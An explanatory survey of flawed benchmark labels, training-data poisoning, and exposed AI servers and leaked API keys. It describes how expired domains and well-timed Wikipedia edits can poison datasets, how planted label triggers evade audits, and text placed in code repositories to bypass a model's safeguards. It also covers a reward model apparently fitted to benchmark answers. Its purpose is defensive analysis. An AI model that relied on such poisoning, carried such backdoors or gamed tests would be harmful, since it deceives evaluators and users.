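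These percentages are not directly comparable. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified covers only tasks that a model had often failed, which are the most likely to have flaws. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. In Humanity's Last Exam, a question could need revision for ambiguous wording even if its answer was right. A narrower check in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam.

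The error rate found also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev found errors in 32.3% of questions. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8%, using a software agent that tested each reference answer by running queries on the database. SQL experts then checked everything the agent flagged. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference answer also counted kindergarten because its writer took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12.

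To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Despite this review, some of the remaining tests reject correct programs, for example because they require a function name that isn't in the task description. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

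### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model has a true error rate of e on a task with two possible answers, and a fraction r of the test labels are wrong at random. The tester counts an error when the model is wrong and the label right, or when the model is right and the label wrong:

observed error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r

If r is 3.3%, a model with a true error rate of 2% appears to have an error rate of about 5.2%, and a model with a true error rate of 4% appears to have one of about 7.0%. The better model still ranks first, but its error rate appears only about 25% lower than the other model's, when it is actually 50% lower.

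This ranking can reverse if one model has learned to reproduce the wrong labels. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 33 of them mislabelled. Model A misses 19 of the 967 correctly labelled questions and answers all 33 mislabelled ones correctly, so the tester counts 52 errors. Model B misses 39 correctly labelled questions, gives the same wrong answer as the label on 25 of the mislabelled ones, and answers the other 8 correctly, so the tester counts only 47. Model B appears better, although it made 64 real mistakes and Model A made 19.

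RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. Yet the best published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, a perfect classifier would score only about 89.5%, and a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

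Several features of the dataset made this possible. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, and a classifier given only features of the identification codes on the pages reaches 69% accuracy. The 10.5% figure depends partly on judgment, because the dataset's creators never published definitions of their 16 categories and Larson and Leach had to write their own.

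Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the labels barely changed their order on the full test. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first. They calculated that a small model would overtake a larger one on the full test if about 9% of the labels were wrong instead of 2.9%.

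Jin and Zhu found bigger changes when they corrected 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark and retested 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places, and the seventh-placed system rose to first when its score went from 62% to 81%. With only 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap places. For FrontierMath, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

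Wrong labels can also help reveal a model that has seen the test in advance. Most reward models, which score chatbot answers, agreed about 38% of the time with the wrong labels Land and Bikel had detected. One highly ranked model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed 78% of the time. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from its answers.

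OpenAI found similar signs in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written. For some tasks, every leading model it tested could also reproduce the original solution or specific details of the task description. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate had reached 80.3% before the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed some of them because the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Such errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses benchmark results when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

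### Where the labels come from

In the ImageNet review, crowd workers, who are a common source of labels, found errors in flagged images at almost the same rate as experts (42% and 41%) and in a fraction of the time. But when the experts thought neither of the two labels offered was right, the crowd workers tended to choose one anyway. Quick, cheap checks may therefore be good enough for finding bad labels but not for replacing them.

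Specialists cost more and still make mistakes. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently on each question, and an expert then reviewed the result. In many other datasets, no person chooses the labels. The captions in large image collections come from the web pages where the images appeared, and the tests in programming benchmarks come from the history of public software projects. Some preference benchmarks use simple rules to decide which answer is better. Land and Bikel give an example about business etiquette in Japan in which the preferred answer claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

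Labels can also come from other models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a set of medical calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4. In one case the model appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Physicians reviewed seven of the errors identified by the audit and agreed with the audit on all seven.

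A dataset's owner may not know that a model made the labels. A contractor's workers who are paid by the piece have an incentive to paste each message into a chatbot. If three workers use the same chatbot, their three votes amount to one, and a majority vote, which protects against independent mistakes, would confirm the chatbot's mistakes.

Mistakes also spread between datasets. Benchmark builders often reuse older questions to save money, and Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that had copied its questions. A buyer who vets only the immediate supplier would miss these errors. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) suggests that organisations adopt "know your supplier" checks, like the ones banks run on their customers. For instance, if a university website offers a dataset, the user should find out whether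 the university made it or just hosts files that anyone can upload.

Each supplier that holds the data can also leak it. The RVL-CDIP dataset consists of documents that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits, and researchers have shared it since 2015. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of its pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced these details with invented ones in the version they released, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

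### Expired web domains

Labelling errors are usually accidents, but the way people distribute large datasets also lets outsiders tamper with them. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the listed address, which the dataset still pairs with the old caption.

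Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. US$60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. With US$1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older dataset of faces. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but US$1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M even on the day it was released, because its creators had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses.

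To test whether such small shares matter, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. They couldn't change the captions, so they chose pictures whose existing captions suited their purpose. The trained model misclassified a chosen image in the way they wanted 60% of the time. When the aim was to make a safety filter treat an image as indecent, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the experiments with poisoned text, too, a small number of examples was enough for a narrow aim.

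This kind of attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. The team therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single match, a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M. The first search covered only domains with more than ten images, and the second covered only a few thousand domains, so the results make a large attack before 2023 unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

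### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Developers who train models on Wikipedia usually use a periodic copy of the whole encyclopedia instead of the live site. Volunteers often remove vandalism from the site within minutes, but a false edit that is online when the software copies the article stays in the copy.

At the time of the study, the software copied English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In 18 months of past edits, about 32% of those that volunteers reversed had stayed online for more than an hour. From these two results, they estimated that if someone had made a well-timed edit to every article, 6.5% of the edits would have ended up in the copy. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest figure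 was 25.3%.

Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive accounts, so no attacker could come close to editing every article. The 6.5% is better understood as the chance that one attempt on one article succeeds. An attacker targeting a single article could try again for the next copy. The researchers made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the estimate in practice.

### What maintainers changed

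The standard remedy for swapped images is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading program. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes.

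One reason for this reluctance may be that the check rejects too many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hashes. A user who enforced the check would have discarded about 1.8 million images, almost all of them presumably harmless. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of these images, but attackers can craft images to fool them. A matching hash also doesn't show that the image was harmless when the maintainer first recorded it.

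The team proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from a mistimed edit. Another option is to hold each copy back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute wait. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

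In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommended similar measures in joint guidance on AI data security. They advised organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes, and use digital signatures so that others can tell who approved a change. These measures would catch a swapped image or a forged file of labels, but not a false label that an authorised contractor had signed. Sherman likewise argues that access controls and encryption work well against theft but don't stop poisoning, and calls for better ways to filter the data itself.

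### Text written to steer models

There is much less evidence that anyone has exploited these weaknesses than that they exist. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that later helped users bypass the safeguards of the language model DeepSeek R1. However, their source is an article that the same researcher co-wrote.

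The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian articles in many languages. Some researchers believe its operators publish mainly for chatbots, and point to chatbots that have repeated its claims. Others reply that this happens mostly on obscure subjects, where there are few other sources. The dispute is hard to settle partly because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A chatbot that quotes one of these sites may have found it through search rather than in its training data, in which case removing the site from the search results would solve the problem. To show an effect on training, researchers would need to test the model with web search switched off, and ideally compare it with a model trained without the articles.

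Label audits are even less likely to reveal an attacker's intent. If an audit of the hospital's message sorter finds forty chest-pain messages marked as routine, either a hurried contractor or a saboteur could have mislabelled them. Finding the errors in one class is weak evidence of sabotage, because honest errors also cluster. In RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach judged 31.3% of the labels in the "letter" category to be wrong, but only 1.5% of those for résumés.

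An audit may also miss a backdoor. If fifty messages contain an odd phrase and all have the label "urgent", a model trained on forty of them will probably learn the connection and predict "urgent" for the other ten. Its predictions would then match every planted label, so software that looks for mismatches between labels and predictions would flag none of them.

Carlini and colleagues could look for attackers because domain registries record when a domain last changed owners. The hospital would need a similar record of who set each label and when. If one account had changed all forty labels in a single evening, the hospital would have reason to investigate the person behind it. If the errors were spread over twenty people and two years, poor instructions would be a more likely explanation.

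## Internet scans for exposed AI servers and keys

Anyone can find exposed servers by sending requests to internet addresses and checking the replies. Security companies do this across the whole internet and publish counts of the AI servers they reach. Their counts for 2025 and 2026 range from about 1,100 to nearly 270,000, mostly because the companies counted different things.

### How a scan works

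A machine on the public internet has a numerical address, and each program that accepts requests on it uses a numbered port. The older address system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a company with enough equipment can try them all. The scanning company Censys does this, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step way to recognise AI servers. The scanner first tries the port that a product normally uses, such as 11434 for Ollama, a popular free program for running language models. A reply shows only that some program is using the port, so the scanner then requests a page and looks for wording specific to the product. Finally, it requests details such as the list of models, and the researchers count the server only if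 it returns them.

A server that returns its list of models to a scanner doesn't require a login, at least for that request. Some teams also send a test prompt. Cisco's researchers sent each server a simple question with a known answer. A right answer meant that the server would run a stranger's prompts, while an "unauthorised" or "forbidden" error meant that it had some access control. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello". *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Rapid7, another security company, read the lists of models but sent the models nothing. Reading a list can't show that a model works, but a test prompt uses the owner's computer without permission. Cisco took its addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to avoid probing strangers' machines, but its test question still probed them.

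A scan can miss servers that use an unusual port or hide the name of their software. Scans also work poorly on IPv6, the newer address system, because it has too many addresses to try one by one. Xie and colleagues searched selected IPv6 ranges and found 281.9 million devices, but confirmed only one exposed Ollama server. The devices were mainly routers and similar equipment, which seldom run language models, so there could still be many exposed AI servers among other kinds of machines on IPv6.

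### How one setting opens a server

By default, Ollama accepts requests only at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. According to Ollama's documentation, this local interface requires no authentication. That makes sense on a laptop, where anyone who can reach the program is already using the machine.

Suppose the hospital runs its message sorter on Ollama. The nurses' inbox software is on another machine, so its requests fail. A developer changes the listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept requests through every network connection the machine has. The inbox starts working, and the developer moves on. If a firewall blocks outside traffic, only people on the hospital's network gain access, but if the machine is a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, everyone on the internet does. Ollama has no login of its own, so anyone who can reach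 it can list the models, use them and add new ones.

An owner can also expose a server without changing this setting. Many people run Ollama through Docker, a program that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's example command for Docker makes the port reachable from outside by default. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help, because Docker routes the traffic around it.

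Some programs also require a key before they will connect to a model. Ollama's instructions for these programs supply a placeholder and describe it as "required but ignored". The server never checks the key, though someone who enters a strong password there might reasonably think it protects the server.

The same problem affects software that gives models access to tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that MCP servers are generally meant for local or trusted networks and the standard doesn't require authentication. Depending on its tools, an exposed MCP server could let a stranger read files, query a database or run commands, which is much worse than losing computing time.

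### Why the counts differ

Four of the counts have received the most attention. Cisco searched for Ollama servers in 2025. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports a joint search with Censys. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a later Censys count of a much wider range of AI-related software. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the fourth count, published by Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections. The table adds Rapid7's scan and an estimate from longform.social, a small publication that compared Shodan and Censys data.

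| Count | Date | What the researchers counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers | Shodan's index, then a test question | 1,139, of which 214 answered with a live model |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at any time in 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108, of which 48% advertised tool use |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Ollama servers exposed at one time | Comparison of Shodan and Censys | 25,000 to 30,000 |
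| Censys, reported by Pogorelec | July 2026 | Addresses with any of 44 AI-related products | Internet-wide scan | 267,915, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025 |
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | Included a check for an HTTP login | 36,769, of which 2% had one |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | Reading the lists of models | 7,675 |

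The largest Ollama count, 175,108 hosts, is a total for nearly ten months. About 63,000 of those hosts (36%) appeared in only one observation. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000, which is close to longform.social's estimate for one day in May. A reasonable starting estimate for the number of Ollama servers open at a given moment is therefore about 25,000, roughly a seventh of the ten-month total. That total may also include some machines more than once, because internet providers often change home customers' addresses, and more than half of the hosts were on telecom companies' networks.

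Cisco's count is low because it could include only servers that Shodan had already indexed under recognisable names and on common ports. It is better treated as a sample. Rapid7's count is harder to reconcile with the May estimate. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that such statistics should exclude likely decoy servers. Decoys may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

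Censys's total is higher because it covers many kinds of software. The most common product is n8n, with 113,926 servers. It passes data between applications such as Slack and Google Drive, and originally had little to do with AI. The second most common is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Sabin (2026) reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. These two products make up over three-fifths of the total, and neither is an inference server.

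OpenClaw also affects the growth rate. Its first release with a control panel came out in January 2026, so it contributed nothing to the October count, but it accounted for just over half of the subsequent increase of about 104,000. Without it, the total would have grown by about 30%, which is still fast, so this one popular product roughly doubled the rate. Such gains can also reverse quickly. Censys saw 85,478 OpenClaw panels on 7 April, and the number had fallen by more than a third by July.

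Choices made after a scan also affect the totals. In an early preview of the same study, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000. The final figures were 9% and 10% lower, respectively, although they covered 44 products instead of 43. Between the two versions, Censys lowered its count of exposed industrial control systems after deciding that some were probably not real, and it may have done the same for AI. The growth rate hardly changed, rising from 61% to 63%, which suggests that the trend is more reliable than the total.

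The percentages also need careful interpretation. Ollama's tool-use label means that a model can write a request for a tool in the right format, but another program has to carry the request out. SentinelLABS takes the label as a sign that a host can execute code and reach other systems. The 48% of hosts that advertise tool use is therefore an upper limit on the share where a stranger could do more than generate text, and probably well above the true share. Mysterium VPN's 2% covers only logins at the level of the web connection (HTTP), so a product that shows its own login page might count as having none.

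### Who publishes the counts

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, and it asked readers to register for its *2026 State of the Internet Report* (2026), which presumably gives it sales leads. Mysterium VPN sells VPNs, a standard remedy for open servers. Hinton's article, written for the insurance trade, presents the findings as a way for underwriters to check applicants.

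Commercial interest gives the companies a reason to publicise the largest number they can defend, but it doesn't make the number false. Censys lowered its own total before final publication, and it notes in its report that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. Its methods are also better documented than most. The peer-reviewed paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) aims to give researchers enough detail to use the company's data soundly, though Durumeric is also the company's chief executive. Commercial interest probably has more influence on which definition a company puts in the headline than on the count itself, since the same scans can be reported as "175,000 hosts" or "23,000 persistent hosts".

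### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

A server is exposed if a stranger can reach it, vulnerable if it has a flaw that the stranger could exploit, and compromised if somebody has broken in. Headlines often describe exposed servers as vulnerable, or vulnerable servers as compromised, without new evidence. Cisco calls the 1,139 servers it found "exposed" in some parts of its text and "vulnerable" in others.

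The n8n figures show how much each step depends on further information. Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers and could read the software version on 89% of them, or about 101,400. Of those, 76% ran a version affected by at least one flaw that scored 9.0 or higher on CVSS:

113,926 × 0.89 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000

Censys reports 76,991 affected servers, or 68% of all exposed n8n servers. If every server with an unreadable version were also affected, the share would be about 79%, so "three in four" is a fair summary.

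The figure is still based on version numbers. Some of the flaws work only with particular settings, but excluding them lowers the share only to 75.9%. A proxy or firewall rule might also block the request that an attacker needs to send, although Censys found that 67% of the n8n servers had no protective proxy in front of them. Xie and colleagues warn that suppliers sometimes repair a flaw without changing the version number, so a scanner can report a flaw that is no longer there. As Sabin notes, the findings don't establish that attackers could exploit these servers, or that anyone has done so.

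A stranger can use the model on an open Ollama server without exploiting any flaw. This may also cost the owner money. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner had signed in to a paid account, strangers could have used the subscription. Rapid7 couldn't tell how many owners had signed in to one, and it found no confirmed case of such theft.

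Rapid7 found evidence that strangers had accessed many of the servers. When someone adds a model to an Ollama server, its name appears in the server's list of models, and 4,209 of the 7,675 lists (54.8%) contained names that the owners were unlikely to have chosen. On 3,091 servers, the names looked like markers, and some included the server's own address. Models on 1,817 servers came from a bare IP address instead of a normal download site. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's machine, the stranger learns that the server accepts outside commands and can make outgoing connections. The lists on 1,190 servers included the names of well-known commercial models. These were probably small free models that somebody had renamed. The groups overlap because one server can show several of these signs.

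On 55 servers, the names contained disguised paths to password files, cloud settings and similar targets. The method resembles one used to exploit an old Ollama flaw that later versions fixed. Rapid7 didn't know which versions these servers ran and could not establish that anyone had obtained the files.

More than half of the open servers showed signs of unauthorised changes, which is stronger evidence than a version number. Whether they all count as compromised depends partly on the definition, because a researcher testing access could leave the same marker as a thief preparing to sell it. Rapid7 advises owners to treat any server with an unexplained entry as compromised, which is sensible because trusting a compromised server does much more harm than suspecting a safe one. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not looked at the list for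 five months. A clean list doesn't prove that a server is safe, since an intruder can delete entries.

### What decoy servers recorded

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up fake Ollama servers as bait and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. News reports repeat this figure more often than any other from decoy servers. A forum discussion, *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*, traces it to a post that GreyNoise published on 8 January 2026.

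Despite the discussion's title, one participant concludes that GreyNoise mostly saw reconnaissance, meaning attempts to find servers and check what they could do. There were two separate campaigns, and the website HackingPassion reports that one sent about 80,000 requests in 11 days. If GreyNoise counted each request as a session, that campaign produced nearly nine-tenths of the total. The total is therefore evidence that somebody was searching hard for AI servers, but a poor measure of how many people were searching.

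The security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, according to HackingPassion, which also gives a rate of 972 attacks a day for 40 days. That rate would make nearly 39,000 attacks, so the rate and the total can't both be right for the same period. Adding Pillar's sessions to GreyNoise's would also be a mistake, because the periods overlap, the same attackers may appear in both counts, and the two companies may define a session differently.

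Kaspersky, a maker of antivirus software, ran a smaller test with a decoy that gives a better idea of what intruders wanted. According to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), the intruders searched systematically for settings files that might contain passwords and keys, and tried to use the decoy to relay calls to Anthropic's models. Their scanning tools also improved during the experiment. Free open models are available almost anywhere, so it makes sense that the intruders were more interested in access to commercial ones.

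Data from decoy servers is biased because decoys attract automated scanners, which try every address, but may miss careful attackers who recognise them. Decoys also hold nothing worth stealing, so they cannot show how often the same attempts succeed against a real company.

### Stolen access and leaked keys

Stolen access to AI models can be resold. HackingPassion describes a marketplace that offers models from more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at 40% to 60% below normal prices. A buyer would pay US$40 to US$60 for use that normally costs US$100. If the seller stole the access, nearly all of that is profit, and the victim is billed the full US$100. HackingPassion attributes the supply to hijacked servers like those in people's homes, but they can't be the only source, because a home server running a free model has no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models unless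 it also holds an account or a key.

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to charge. The provider usually can't tell the owner from a thief who has copied the key. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victims' expense. In the worst case Sysdig modelled, a victim could lose US$46,000 a day, though nobody in its example is known to have been billed that much. Thieves can also use stolen access to commit further crimes, and Sysdig has since described an operation that ran autonomous attack agents.

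Gateways are particularly attractive targets. A gateway is a program that connects a company's software to several AI providers and holds a key for each. According to Censys, a single break-in at a server running LiteLLM, a popular gateway, exposes the keys for every provider the server uses. The number of exposed LiteLLM servers almost doubled in the nine months to July 2026. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon has found AI agents scanning the internet for gateways that hold keys.

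Keys can also leak without a break-in. A developer may write a key into a program while testing it and later publish the code. Many providers give all their keys a fixed prefix, so software can find them among millions of public files. Deleting the key from the latest version often doesn't help, because code-sharing sites normally keep earlier versions. Anyone who has already copied the key also still has it, so the only real fix is to cancel it.

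A safer practice is to keep keys in a separate settings file, often called ".env", that the developer doesn't publish. But a misconfigured web server can send this file to anyone who requests it. *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026) describes a Mysterium VPN search for such files, which found them at 12 million addresses according to Security Affairs' *12 Million exposed .env files reveal widespread security failures*. This is about 45 times Censys's count of addresses with AI-related software. However, the figure is not an estimate of leaked AI keys, because it covers every kind of website and a settings file may contain a database password, an expired key or nothing secret.

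Some keys stay valid until somebody cancels them. According to Ollama's documentation, for example, keys for its cloud service do not expire. If a developer accidentally published such a key in 2026 and nobody noticed and cancelled it, it could still work in 2030.

Keys can also leak through prompts sent to AI providers. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to providers and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. The test revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three providers, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). A developer who pastes a settings file into a chatbot to ask why a program won't start may thus leak a key without publishing anything.

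### Remedies and how many owners use them

The first remedy is to keep the server off the public internet. Kaspersky recommends that a model serving a single machine accept only local requests. If other machines need it, the owner can put it on a private network or behind a VPN and require a login. Cornelißen warns that the example web server setup in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests to the model, so the owner has to add the login. Limiting the server's outgoing connections also stops a stranger from making it fetch a model from an unknown address.

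Rate limits and spending caps reduce the loss when other protections fail. At Sysdig's worst-case rate, a thief with a stolen key could run up US$138,000 in charges in three days. A spending cap of US$100 a day would limit the loss to US$300. Key rotation, or regularly replacing keys and cancelling the old ones, limits how long a stolen key works. Monthly rotation still gives a thief up to a month, so AppSec Adventures' summary of Kaspersky's advice recommends tokens that expire quickly.

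Cisco also suggests changing the default port and removing the software's name from the server's replies. This makes a server harder to find but doesn't stop anyone who finds it from using it. If many owners did this, published counts of exposed servers would fall even though just as many were open.

There is little good evidence on how many owners follow this advice. Mysterium VPN's 2% is the most discouraging figure. In 2024, Trend Micro found 80 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another program for running language models, and 57 had no apparent authentication. OpenClaw panels were better protected. Censys counted 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January 2026, as described in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), and most still required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could do anything. People exposed both OpenClaw and Ollama, so the contrast between them suggests that a product's design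 affects security more than its owners' diligence does.

These percentages also leave out the most careful owners. If the hospital moves its sorter to a private network, the scan can no longer find it. Suppose 100,000 organisations run such servers, 90,000 keep them private, and 200 of the remaining 10,000 require a login. A scan would find a login on only 2% of the servers it could reach, although more than 90% of the organisations have protected theirs. The true proportion of protected organisations could be far lower than this, but a scan of public addresses can't measure it.

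Internet providers may be able to reduce exposure more than individual owners can. Xie and colleagues repeated a 2021 search of 15 networks in India, China and the United States and found nearly five times as many devices, but the number answering on port 8080, which websites and control panels often use, fell from 3.5 million to 78,000. They searched only part of each network the second time, which explains some of the decreases. However, exposure did not rise in proportion even in networks where they found many more devices, and they think providers had begun to filter incoming traffic. Such filtering would protect a hospital whose developer had chosen the wrong listening address, if the server was on a filtered network and not in a rented cloud account.

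## Vulnerability records and failures to check input

A scan like Censys's search for vulnerable n8n servers depends on CVE records, which list the product versions that have a flaw. Researchers also use these records to learn which mistakes are common in AI software. Many of these mistakes are failures to validate input, and most are straightforward to fix, though prompt injection is not.

### What a record contains

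MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) records a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models. It includes a short description, the affected versions (all before 0.17.1), a CWE weakness type, severity scores, links to the corrected code and advice for people who can't upgrade yet. Echo, one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, supplied most of this information.

Echo scored the flaw at 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1 of CVSS and 8.8 (high) under version 4.0. A hospital that promises to fix every critical flaw within a week would therefore have to meet that deadline under version 3.1 but not under version 4.0. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that it knew of no exploitation, but it did so the day the record came out.

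The fix became public on 25 February 2026, and Echo published the vulnerability record 68 days later, on 4 May. In the meantime, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the corrected code, while a hospital whose security scanner matches software versions to CVE numbers would have had no warning.

The record has no field that marks Ollama as AI software. Anyone who wants to count AI-related records has to decide which ones belong.

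### Counting AI-related records

Most counts start with a keyword search, which picks up some irrelevant records. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the security advisories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "ollama". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They then read the documentation of the 133 affected packages and found that 35 of the advisories, or 12%, concerned packages unrelated to language models.

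Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues present the longest series in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They filtered CVE records by keyword, then used a language model to check the remaining records and assign each to one or more of eight groups.

| Year | All CVE records | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% |
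| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

The definition of "AI-related" is broad. Of the 6,086 records, 3,127 (51%) concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. These chips train and run most models, but they also render video games, and a driver flaw on a gaming computer has little to do with AI. Without the hardware group, the total would be 2,959. Machine-learning frameworks account for 1,624 records, tools and applications for language models for 1,243, and agents for 363, with some overlap between groups.

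The classifier also seems to have mislabeled some records. It assigned 102 to MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Girnus and colleagues date 95 of these to 2025 and none to 2024, so the other seven would have to be from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the protocol. Seven errors hardly affect the total, but they suggest that nobody checked every record by hand.

Using data from January, the team forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for 2026. According to NIST (2026), submissions of all CVE records were nearly a third higher in the first three months of the year than in the same period of 2025. If AI-related records grew at that rate all year, they would reach about 2,800, so the low end of the forecast implies no increase in AI's share of all CVE records.

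### More flaws or more searching

The number of vulnerability records depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. It nearly tripled in 2021, when Google audited its machine-learning library, TensorFlow. Girnus and colleagues call that spike "artificial", but they describe the growth in 2025 as real because it was spread over many products.

Part of the increase, however, came from growth in CVE records generally. All records increased by 17.9% in 2025. At that rate, the 1,583 AI-related records of 2024 would have grown to about 1,866, so general growth accounts for 283 of the 547 additional records. The other 264 need an explanation specific to AI. New products are probably part of it, since records about agents rose from 74 to 263 in a year. But researchers were also searching harder. In 2025, the Berlin edition of the hacking contest Pwn2Own included AI infrastructure for the first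 time. Girnus and colleagues expect this to cause a surge in reported flaws, as earlier additions to the contest did.

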